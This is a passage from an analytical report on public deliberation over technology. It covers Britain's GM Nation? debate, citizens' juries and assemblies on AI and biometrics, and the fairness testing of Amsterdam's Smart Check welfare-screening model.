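|---|---|---|
| We don't know enough about long-term health effects | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit the environment (questionnaire: less pesticide and fertiliser) | 14% | 44% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers (questionnaire: cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |

The two groups differ by only 8 points on whether we know enough about long-term effects, but by 30 to 43 points on benefits. The people who chose to take part therefore reflected the public's worries about long-term effects fairly well but its hopes very poorly. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, conclude that British opinion was fragmented, with much ambivalence alongside outright opposition.

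Weighting the questionnaires by age and sex would not have fixed this, because the respondents differed from the population mainly in their opinions, which censuses do not record. Women and people aged 35 to 54 were over-represented and were the most hostile groups, but 58% of each wanted a permanent ban, compared with 54% of all respondents. Even among men, only 12% were happy to eat GM food.

### The 77 people whom the organisers recruited

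The organisers had expected committed people to dominate the open meetings, so they recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population and put them in ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members read the official material and whatever else they could find, and kept diaries of what they learned.

These participants began less certain than those at the open meetings and more willing to accept that GM might have benefits. After two weeks they were more convinced of some benefits, especially for medicine and developing countries, and more worried about the risks most often associated with GM. Most wanted a delay rather than a permanent ban, with more tests, firm regulation, benefits for society and not only for producers, and trustworthy answers about health and the environment.

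The organisers drew one of their main messages from these groups, that people's attitudes harden as they engage with GM. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only 77 participants and no comparison group to show how much opinion would have changed over the two weeks anyway. Participants also chose their own reading, and the organisers admitted that most relied on second-hand reports of research, often from interested parties. A Danish panel would have spent that time questioning experts with opposing views. It might have reached the same conclusion, but critics would have had less reason to attribute the result to what participants had read.

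Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend raised a different objection in a letter to *Nature*, disputing the organisers' use of the recruited groups as a control to show that the open participants broadly shared the public's views. The Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* reports that the organisers responded by playing down that claim and stressing what the groups showed about changing views, which is the better use of so small a sample.

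### What the evaluators criticised

Rowe and colleagues judged the debate by its sponsors' aims, by what participants said they valued, and by criteria from earlier research, such as representativeness, early involvement and influence on policy. They found that participants enjoyed the large meetings and generally thought them fair and competently run.

The evaluators' main criticism was that participants were unrepresentative of the population and more negative about GM food. They also found the aims unclear. They received the board's list of objectives only after the first workshop, and most of the objectives were too vague to measure. One of the board's indicators of success was whether its report could "reasonably be said to have had an impact on Government", but the evaluators concluded that its influence was minor.

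The debate was also short of time and money. It had a budget of £500,000, according to the Open University, and lasted six weeks. The leader of the evaluation said that such exercises need careful design and "need not to be rushed", according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003) reports that a parliamentary committee called the debate "an opportunity missed".

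The schedule did the most to weaken the link between the strands. The government had promised the public comprehensive evidence that answered their questions. But Greenpeace's *"Independent" review of GM science released* (2003) records that the science review came out on 21 July, three days after the debate ended. The results of the government's field trials followed in October. The public's concerns had influenced the scientists' list of topics, but nobody at the summer's meetings could read the scientists' answers.

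### The decision of March 2004

The field trials, which began as a separate project, mattered more to the decision than any of the three strands. The government had started them after English Nature warned that herbicide-resistant crops might harm wildlife. These crops survive weedkillers that kill the plants around them, which can leave less food for insects and birds. Researchers found that GM beet and oilseed rape, grown with their weedkillers, were worse for wildlife than the conventional crops, while GM maize was better.

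On 9 March 2004 Beckett announced that Britain would oppose growing the beet and rape commercially anywhere in the EU under the weedkiller regime used in the trials. She agreed in principle to the maize, provided that farmers grew it as in the trials or in another way that didn't harm the environment, and that the company monitored herbicide use.

The trials could measure how much wildlife lived in each field, but somebody had to decide which kind of conventional farming was the right comparison, and that choice was disputed. Many farmers in the trials had used atrazine, a powerful weedkiller, on the conventional maize, and the EU was about to phase it out. The Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, called the comparison invalid because almost any crop would look good next to a field sprayed with atrazine. Beckett replied that a newer analysis in *Nature* had examined the problem and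 that the result still held.

Beckett also told parliament that the best and the worst crops for the environment in the trials were both conventional, and that the government had far less control over conventional crops. A rule that put every GM crop in a stricter category than every conventional one would therefore not have sorted these crops by the harm they did. The law treated GM crops as a separate group because of how breeders made them, and the trials could not justify that distinction.

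The three strands were less visible in her statement. She cited the science review against both a blanket ban and a blanket approval. She used the economic review's point that the benefits were small so far but could grow as a reason to keep deciding case by case. She read the public debate as a call for caution, strong regulation and labelling, and said that existing and planned rules met it. These included a code of practice to keep GM and other crops apart, and possible compensation, funded by the GM industry, for farmers who suffered losses. Some of this resembles what the recruited groups had asked for, but the advisory commission had recommended the code separately, so the debate may have changed little.

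Whittingdale asked what the point of the debate had been if the government ignored it, and claimed it had shown that 90% of the public opposed commercial growing. The debate had not shown this, as the representative survey makes clear. Beckett answered that the commission had never intended a referendum. She was right, but many participants had suspected from the start that ministers would ignore the results, and their suspicion was partly justified because there was no agreed rule for using them.

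Farmers did not grow the maize either. The company behind it withdrew soon after the approval, as the headline of Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out* indicates. By 15 April, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004), there was no realistic prospect of commercial GM growing in Britain for several years. The delay the recruited groups had wanted came from a company's decision rather than a minister's.

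### Different questions, and some disputed facts

In the talk *Perceptions and Public Policy*, Pidgeon (2004), one of the evaluators, describes science, economics and public debate as kinds of evidence with different criteria for a decision. Roughly, scientists look for measurable risk, economists look for costs and benefits, and the public also considers values and trust. This view implies that the strands mostly dealt with different questions, and their main conclusions support that. A crop can have caused no verified harm, offer farmers little, and come from companies that people distrust.

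The apparent conflict over health is largely of this kind too. The scientists' finding of no verified harm in seven years can be true even if, as most of the public thought, we knew too little about the long term. The two groups differed over how much evidence to demand before eating something, which is a question of inductive risk. Leifert's resignation suggests that the scientists were not unanimous about this.

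But people also disagreed about facts. Of those who returned questionnaires, 71% disagreed that GM crops would need less pesticide and fertiliser than traditional ones, and 75% disagreed that they could benefit developing countries. Researchers can investigate both claims crop by crop, and the public's values don't settle them. The respondents were also self-selected, and their views on developing countries were very different from those of the rest of the public.

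Ministers had to make one decision, and it depended largely on which question they chose to answer. European rules required an assessment of each crop's risks to health and the environment, and the maize did reasonably well on that test. The recruited groups had also asked for demonstrated benefits to society. The maize would probably have failed that test, since the government's own economists had found little benefit even for farmers. Ministers could have applied the public's criterion without rejecting any scientific finding, though they might have had trouble defending a refusal under European law.

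Because the strands ran in parallel, nobody could plausibly accuse the scientists of adjusting their findings to suit opinion at the public meetings, or of telling the public what to think. This was also faster than running the strands one after another, and it showed that measured risk and public support could both be low.

The drawback was that neither side could respond to the other. Citizens couldn't ask King's panel why seven years was long enough, and the panel couldn't find out whether its answer would have reassured them. If the government had waited until the trial results came out in October, recruited groups could have questioned the scientists and economists about the findings. A representative survey, which Pidgeon and colleagues recommend as a standard part of such exercises, could then have tested how widely the public shared the groups' conditions. This would have delayed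 the decision by some months, but the delay would have mattered little because Beckett did not expect anyone to plant the maize commercially before spring 2005.

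## Citizens' juries and assemblies on AI

Most participants in Britain's GM debate had volunteered, and ministers had no agreed rule for using their opinions. Several organisers have since run citizens' panels on AI whose members were more representative of the population, and sometimes a regulator wanted their advice. A panel can help set risk tiers only if its members distinguish between uses of AI. Some panels did this in detail, while others asked for safeguards on AI in general.

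### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The two goals can conflict because some of the most accurate systems are so complex that nobody can say how they reached a particular answer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and a publicly funded research centre on patient safety paid for the juries.

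The organisers advertised mostly on a job website, according to van der Veer, Riste and colleagues' *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). From 451 applicants they picked 36 who roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match national survey answers on how comfortable people were with fully automated decisions. Matching on opinion addresses the main problem with the GM questionnaires, whose respondents differed from other Britons mostly in their opinions. But people who answer an advert for five days' work at £500 are not a random sample, so these juries fit the definition of a mini-public only loosely.

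After hearing from expert witnesses, the jurors compared three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but anyone could trace its full reasoning. System B was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors mattered, though not how. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The jurors voted on which system to use for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and judging whether an offender is likely to reoffend.

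| Use | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (most accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For the two medical uses, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasted organs. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came up. Jurors valued accuracy less in recruitment because they thought a job might not have one best candidate, and an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, some doubted that software could judge something as abstract as the potential to reoffend. Jurors also worried more about biased data in hiring and policing than in stroke diagnosis, and thought an explanation would help people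 notice and challenge it. But some argued that a machine might correct the prejudices of recruiters and police officers.

Experts and lawyers have tended to call for explanation in general. A recital of the EU's data protection law mentions a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, but legislators dropped it from the binding articles. In a survey of 170 physicians, 88% preferred AI that can explain itself, but the researchers didn't ask how much accuracy the physicians would give up for it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study, put this trade-off to members of the public, who prioritized accuracy. The jurors prioritized accuracy only in medicine. Van der Veer's team conclude that rules on explanation should differ between fields.

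This is awkward for a law with one high-risk tier and one set of duties. A missed stroke is among the most severe harms in the four scenarios, so a regulator who sorts by severity would treat the diagnostic software strictly. Yet the jurors cared much less about explanation in the stroke scenario than in recruitment. The AI Act partly avoids the problem because its right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers decisions based on most Annex III systems, such as hiring software, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

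The organisers' choice of witnesses may have caused some of the contrast between medicine and the other uses. For medicine, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker at a stroke charity. For the other two uses, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. Hearing from such a witness might have made jurors favour explanation even more strongly for those uses, so it isn't clear that the choice of witnesses exaggerated the difference.

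A more serious limitation is that the organisers chose the accuracy levels to give clear options, rather than to reflect real systems. If system C had been only slightly more accurate than system B, some jurors would probably have changed their votes. In practice a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, so there is no trade-off. The votes therefore show what these jurors valued, but an engineer would still have to find out whether a particular hospital or employer faces the trade-off.

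The ICO used the juries' findings in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context of a decision and its effect on the people concerned. This fits the jurors' votes, but each organisation still decides how much explanation its context requires.

### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

Between February and October 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, asked 50 people what is acceptable in biometric technology, which identifies people by physical features such as face, voice or fingerprint. According to Peppin's *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021), the members came from around Bristol and Manchester and spent 60 hours in workshops, which moved online because of the pandemic. A recruitment agency chose them for variety, including in their attitudes to data,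 rather than by lot.

The speakers included an officer of the Metropolitan Police, a campaigner from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, companies that sell biometric systems, the ICO, and two former commissioners for biometrics and surveillance cameras. The Institute also held separate workshops for people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people, because earlier research suggested that biometric systems often affect them more. These groups helped choose the topics before the main workshops began, and at least one participant from each sat on the Council.

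The members sorted some uses into acceptable and unacceptable:

| Use | What members recommended |
|---|---|
| Social control | Not acceptable |
| Immunity passports | Members weren't fully comfortable with them |
| Cameras watching crowds, such as outside a railway station | Seemed acceptable, though views on crime prevention were mixed |
| Body-worn cameras directed at individuals | Not acceptable, because of the disproportionate effect on Black people and other ethnic minorities |
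| National security | Justified, if someone defines it properly |
| Private companies | Only if customers opt in, and without sharing data between companies |

Some of these judgements differ from EU law. The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, while these members seemed more relaxed about cameras pointed at a crowd than at one person. Experience may explain this. Members discussed how police had abused stop-and-search powers, and a young Black man feared that the technology would reinforce the suspicion he already faced.

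Most of the recommendations applied to biometrics in general. Members wanted a dedicated law with serious penalties, an independent body that could license uses, better data security, and clear information about who holds what. One recommendation was that nobody should introduce the technology on a large scale until such a law was in place. The organisers collected statements from several small groups and did not seek agreement across the Council, so some recommendations contradict each other.

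### What accuracy tests can settle

One contradiction concerned accuracy. A recommendation required 99% for police uses and at least 95% for others, while another required 100%. Testers can check whether a system meets such a target only after someone defines what the percentage measures.

Suppose police use a facial recognition system to scan 50,000 faces outside a station, and ten belong to people they are looking for. If the system is right about 99% of the wanted people and 99% of everyone else, it will most likely recognise all ten. It will also flag about 500 innocent passers-by, so roughly 98% of its alerts will be wrong. The police can reduce the false alarms by requiring a closer match, but they will then miss more of the people they want. No test can show how many innocent people an officer may reasonably stop to catch one more suspect.

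An overall accuracy figure can also hide differences between groups. A system that is 99.5% accurate for nine-tenths of the population and 94.5% accurate for the remaining tenth is still 99% accurate overall. The Council heard that many facial recognition systems were less accurate for Black and Asian people, and some members asked developers to remove this bias before anyone used the systems. Testing can show whether the gap has closed.

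Some speakers then asked what would happen if the technology became perfectly accurate. Members largely thought it would still need safeguards, since all biometric technology carries risks. One member said police might put someone on a watchlist for attending a climate protest. The website Interface gives a similar example, in which shops disproportionately add people of colour to their watchlists. In both cases, a perfectly accurate system would still identify people who had been unfairly listed.

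The demand for 100% may have partly expressed distrust. Taken literally, it would ban every biometric system, because none is perfect, yet members accepted several uses. A facilitator could have shown them the station example and asked which mix of errors they would tolerate. Their answer would have been more useful to a regulator than any of the three percentages.

In late 2022 the ICO worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute to reconvene the Council and ask members to comment on the ICO's proposed biometrics guidance. The Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) describes them as an expert public panel by then, with detailed views on consent, data storage and ways to opt out. They thought the ICO had made a good start but needed to work on enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK Citizen's Biometrics Council says ICO guidance is a step in the right direction*.

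A legal review that the Institute commissioned alongside the Council reached conclusions similar to those of the Council's lay members. It found that Britain urgently needed new legislation and called for a moratorium on biometric surveillance until it was passed, the Law Gazette reported. Parliament moved more slowly, and in 2025 the country still had only a patchwork of laws on biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*. By then the Institute was proposing a risk-based rulebook like the AI Act.

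### The assemblies in Switzerland and Belgium

The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland chose its members by lottery. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, according to *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), by the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a survey, and 177 of those were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting the odds to balance age, sex, education and politics. The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025.

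Before any deliberation, 70% of the residents surveyed wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly, and 90% wanted systems to make clear when people are dealing with a machine. More people were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking (81%) than about biased or unfair decisions (50%). Much of the AI Act's high-risk list covers decisions in areas such as hiring, welfare and policing, so a list based on this survey would probably have different priorities.

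The assembly did not sort AI uses into tiers in its 20 proposals. Members asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical practice, a label for works made by humans, stronger copyright, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted more money for sports clubs and theatres to keep people meeting in person. In their preamble, they opposed letting AI make decisions in their place and asked that everyone remain free not to use it. Taken literally, the first principle could rule out automated decisions on benefits or credit, but the members did not specify which decisions they meant.

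No authority had promised to act on the proposals. The EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly with the University of Geneva, describes them as a working basis for academic and political discussion. In the Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, co-director Marcel Salathé says he hopes for a similar process nationwide.

Belgium held a government-backed panel of about 60 randomly selected residents over three weekends in early 2024, when it chaired the Council of the EU. The residents discussed what Europe should want from AI and wrote general messages rather than a list of permitted and forbidden uses. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could not change what the Act would ban.

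### How the question affects the answer

The two British juries distinguished most clearly between uses because the organisers gave them four uses and three options. The Biometrics Council considered an open question about one family of technologies and distinguished between some uses. The Swiss and Belgian panels discussed AI as a whole and mostly produced general aims. Differences between the countries may also have contributed, but a group with four days to discuss all of AI can hardly go through the eight areas of Annex III.

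A regulator who wants help with tiers would therefore have to ask about particular uses and state the trade-offs of each option. Polls are poorly suited to this. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, notes that polling gives only broad indicators of how people judge different proposals. In the four-country survey, for example, most people chose to regulate nearly every system "in some way". A jury can spend a morning discussing what that should mean for one system.

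The rule for reaching agreement also affects which proposals advance. Tang describes an online deliberation with 44 tables of ten people, in which an AI system showed transcripts, encouraged quiet participants and limited interruptions to five seconds. Each table had to find ideas that everyone could live with, and only those went further. Tang says the most drastic proposals never did.

This consent rule makes it harder for a few extremists to dominate, but it also tends to favour safeguards over the prohibited tier, even when most members want a ban. If nine people at a table want to ban a use and one can't accept that, the ban goes no further, while a milder safeguard may survive. Under a majority vote, the ban would pass easily.

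### Organisers' influence

Organisers usually choose the speakers and write the question, so they may get the answer they want. The Ada Lovelace Institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, before it set up the Council. Its staff prepared the evidence with an advisory group. Some of the group's members, from the police, the ICO and the biometrics company Yoti, also spoke as experts, so the Institute did not choose only its allies as speakers. Council members generally felt that the problem needed more than sweeping bans, so they did not simply adopt the Institute's view.

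The organiser's influence is a greater concern in the Swiss case. The EPFL AI Center ran and partly funded the assembly, and its co-director gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. In one of their proposals, members asked politicians for lasting funding for AI research and gave EPFL as an example. Members also viewed AI more favourably after the assembly than before it. These results could have an innocent explanation, since 57% of the survey's respondents already trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. But if a trade union had run the assembly, members might have heard different speakers and asked for something else.

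Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which shows that they felt fairly treated, but people can't easily notice that a speaker is missing if they have never heard of that speaker. Independent review before the event is a better safeguard. The British juries had three outside overseers who checked the scenarios, witness briefs and questionnaires for bias towards accuracy or explanation, and the organisers published the materials. Organisers can also let members help choose the experts, as the Danish consensus conferences did. These measures reduce the organisers' influence, though somebody still has to choose the panel's topic.

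### Small numbers and disagreement between panels

Thirty-six people are a small sample, but how much this matters depends on how close the vote was. If the jurors had been a random sample who voted independently, the 92% vote for system C in kidney matching would imply support of about 78% to 97% in the population, and the 56% vote for system B in recruitment would imply about 40% to 70%. A regulator could act on the kidney vote with some confidence, but the recruitment vote doesn't establish that a majority of the public prefers system B.

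The recruitment votes also differed between the cities. In Manchester the 18 jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, but in Coventry 14 chose system B. Both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators. If everyone voted independently, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 2% of the time, though one such result is less surprising among four comparisons. Jurors also influence each other over five days of discussion, so 18 votes from one jury carry less information than 18 independent votes.

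This is a problem for anyone who wants a tier to be procedurally objective. A regulator who had commissioned only one jury would have reported that the public wanted a compromise in recruitment if the jury was in Coventry, or that it was deadlocked if the jury was in Manchester. The votes on the other three uses were similar in both cities. The sensible response is to run several panels on the same question and trust the results that recur, as when separate Carnegie Mellon groups gave similar rankings of homeland security risks. That costs more, and it will sometimes show that the public has no stable judgement.

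The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools which group and summarise comments can extend deliberation beyond samples of tens or hundreds. Such tools would help organisers read the comments, but Britain's GM debate had 36,500 questionnaires and still misrepresented the public's hopes because the respondents had selected themselves. In 2022, Meta instead held small-group online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. A group that size can give much more stable results, but Meta still decided what to do with the answers.

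### Why people outside the room should accept the result

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving a mini-public the power to decide would require everyone else to defer to it blindly, even if it were large and perfectly fair. Citizens can vote out a politician who ignores them, but they have no such control over 40 people drawn by lot.

Supporters often reply that the members are people like us, so they decide as we would. Lafont answers that deliberation changes them. They may resemble the public when they arrive, but by the end they have changed their minds after hearing evidence that the public hasn't heard. People outside the room then have no particular reason to accept a view they don't share, and they can't assume that they would have ended up in the majority if they had taken part.

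The Swiss members' more favourable view of AI is a small example of this change. The juries show why people outside a panel cannot assume they would have voted with its majority. A woman rejected by CV-ranking software might hear that the Coventry jury preferred partial explanation by 14 votes to four, but she could have been one of the four, and the Manchester jury split evenly three ways. On kidney transplants, though, the two juries together gave 33 of their 36 votes to the same system, so she could reasonably guess that she would have agreed. Lafont's argument is therefore weaker when separate panels reach the same lopsided result.

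Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends giving randomly chosen citizens more power. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to govern, while elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. She also thinks a varied group will notice problems that a group of similar experts would miss. People already defer to bodies they don't control, such as courts or a parliament won by a party they voted against.

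That is a good reply to anyone who thinks elected politicians are the only legitimate representatives, but it doesn't fully answer Lafont. A voter on the losing side can campaign to reverse the result at the next election, whereas a panel disbands when its work is done. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related argument that research on AI and democracy should focus on lasting publics rather than temporary groups. Landemore's plans combine assemblies with referendums where possible. The referendums would meet much of Lafont's objection by giving everyone the final say, though people who have not deliberated could then overrule those who have.

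None of the British, Swiss or Belgian panels had the power to decide, so nobody outside them had to defer to them. Lafont does not object to panels that only inform or challenge public debate. But a government can ignore such a panel with few consequences.

### An assembly to set the pace of frontier AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a far more ambitious citizens' assembly, which would represent the diversity of humanity, remain independent of AI companies and governments, and help to slow the development of the most powerful models. In September 2026, shortly before the proposal was published, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the frontier needed pacing. But each company fears that its competitors will carry on if it slows down, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other.

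Landemore and Tang compare this to the game theory problem called a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects somebody else to. Each hunter therefore needs assurance that the others are staying. For AI, this would take verification and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators see inside their systems, but evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

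The comparison works only if each side prefers a shared slowdown to a lead. If one government would rather be ahead even when its rival holds back, no witness can solve the problem. Even an independent assembly might not be credible to both sides. A hundred people chosen to match the world's population would include about 17 from China and four from the United States, so American officials might not consider it neutral.

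*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that assemblies set acceptable levels of risk in advance and later review whether institutions respected them. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because this takes speed and knowledge that assemblies lack. The division seems sensible, but it depends on specialists being able to measure the risk. If an assembly accepted a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from a new model, nobody would know how to test whether the model met that limit.

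Landemore proposes a quicker route in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from the technology and what it should never do. People would then correct the resulting draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and a global one could later amend or replace it. She accepts that chatbot users are unrepresentative and that the models summarising their answers are not value-neutral. She defends the plan by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected those constitutions rather than discarding them.

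The final document would have roughly the force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. At the start, companies would have even more freedom. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, which made its outputs less biased in some areas. Landemore complains that the company relied on a small internal team, a few outside experts and Claude itself for its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude models should behave.

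The more immediate proposals are advisory. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation to inform international talks. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that can't make binding rules. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has called for a citizens' assembly on AI. An earlier Irish assembly led to the 2018 referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion. But ordinary laws on AI don't need a referendum, and no Irish vote could change the EU's lists of banned and high-risk AI uses.

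## Amsterdam's welfare-screening model and the council of benefit recipients

A panel chosen by lot mostly judges AI that will affect other people. When Amsterdam built a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, it consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who told the city to stop. The city continued for another twenty months and stopped after a pilot in which the model seemed to treat some groups unfairly. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) is the fullest account, and comes from a joint investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

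### What the model predicted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, and applicants may have to wait for money during them. But if the city pays someone too much, it later demands the money back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city's aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

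The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. The city wanted it to replace the caseworker's initial review and refer fewer people to investigators, a larger share of whom would have made real errors. The city projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. Scores above 0.56 led to further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. They left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model couldn't reject anyone. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's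 public Algorithm Register, says one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so suspicious cases were overrepresented in the training data. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If investigators had checked some groups' papers more closely, they would have found more errors there, and the model would have learned that those groups make more errors. The labels, like the pathologists' tumour counts, contained judgements that later calculations could not remove.

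### The Participation Council's objections

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, some benefit recipients and others representatives of interest groups. The city government had empowered it to advise on welfare policy, whether or not officials asked, and had promised to involve it early (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015). But officials didn't need its consent. They presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after the design work began, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council told the city to discontinue the experiment.

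The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections by the council. The council thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was applying algorithms to residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

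Only the objection about age concerned which people the model would wrongly suspect. Engineers could act on that objection, and they removed age and some other variables. Better accuracy would not have answered the objection about proportionality, because even a model that never flagged the wrong person would have profiled everyone else to find the few it flagged. The objection about democratic control was justified too. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

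The 3% figure supports the council's position less than it seems to. The model looked for mistakes as well as fraud, so more than 3% of applications may have contained something to find. The city also needed much of the same information to decide on the benefit. The stronger objection is that officials would use the data to score everyone who asked for help as a possible problem.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group and its members feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one, because the national government had used an algorithm in its childcare benefits system and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. De Koning was probably right that no version would have satisfied the council, but we should also expect that from people who object to the practice rather than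 to its error rate.

Experts also disagreed with each other. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city on its algorithms, largely agreed with the benefit recipients.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city tested for bias by looking at false positives, meaning applications that the model flagged but that did not need investigation. There are several ways to turn these into a rate. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model:

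| Measure | What it compares | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

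The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of wrongful investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the model's efficiency. This is a sensible reason, but it is a reason about which harm matters most. The measures are also connected:

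False positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

For Dutch applicants, this is 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%. If the model flags one group more often, its flags must be more reliable for that group for it to wrongly flag equal shares of both. The city therefore couldn't equalise both the share of applicants wrongly flagged and the reliability of the flags unless the model flagged both groups equally often or made no mistakes.

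Even the two measures with similar names can conflict. The percentages in the table imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the city had brought the false positive share to exactly 15% for both groups, the model would have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (15 divided by 40.3), but only 28% of the Dutch ones. This would be fair by the city's measure, but arguably unfair to non-Dutch applicants who had filled in every form correctly.

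### The correction and the pilot

In May 2022 the city's analysts tried the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers for bias.

| Who or what selected the applications | Wrongful flags by nationality | Wrongful flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More likely for Dutch people | More likely for women |
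| Original model, in testing | 30% more likely for non-Dutch people; almost twice as likely for non-Western as for Western nationalities | 14% more likely for men |
| Corrected model, in testing | About equal | Still more likely for men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | More likely for Dutch people | 22% more likely for women |

The model was not given anyone's nationality, but it could learn from characteristics that are more common in some nationalities than in others. To correct this, the team reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that were worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that were not, they did the opposite. This made characteristics more common among non-Western applicants weaker signs that a case was worth investigating.

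The correction nearly closed the gap the city had targeted, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the correction widened that gap too. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children.

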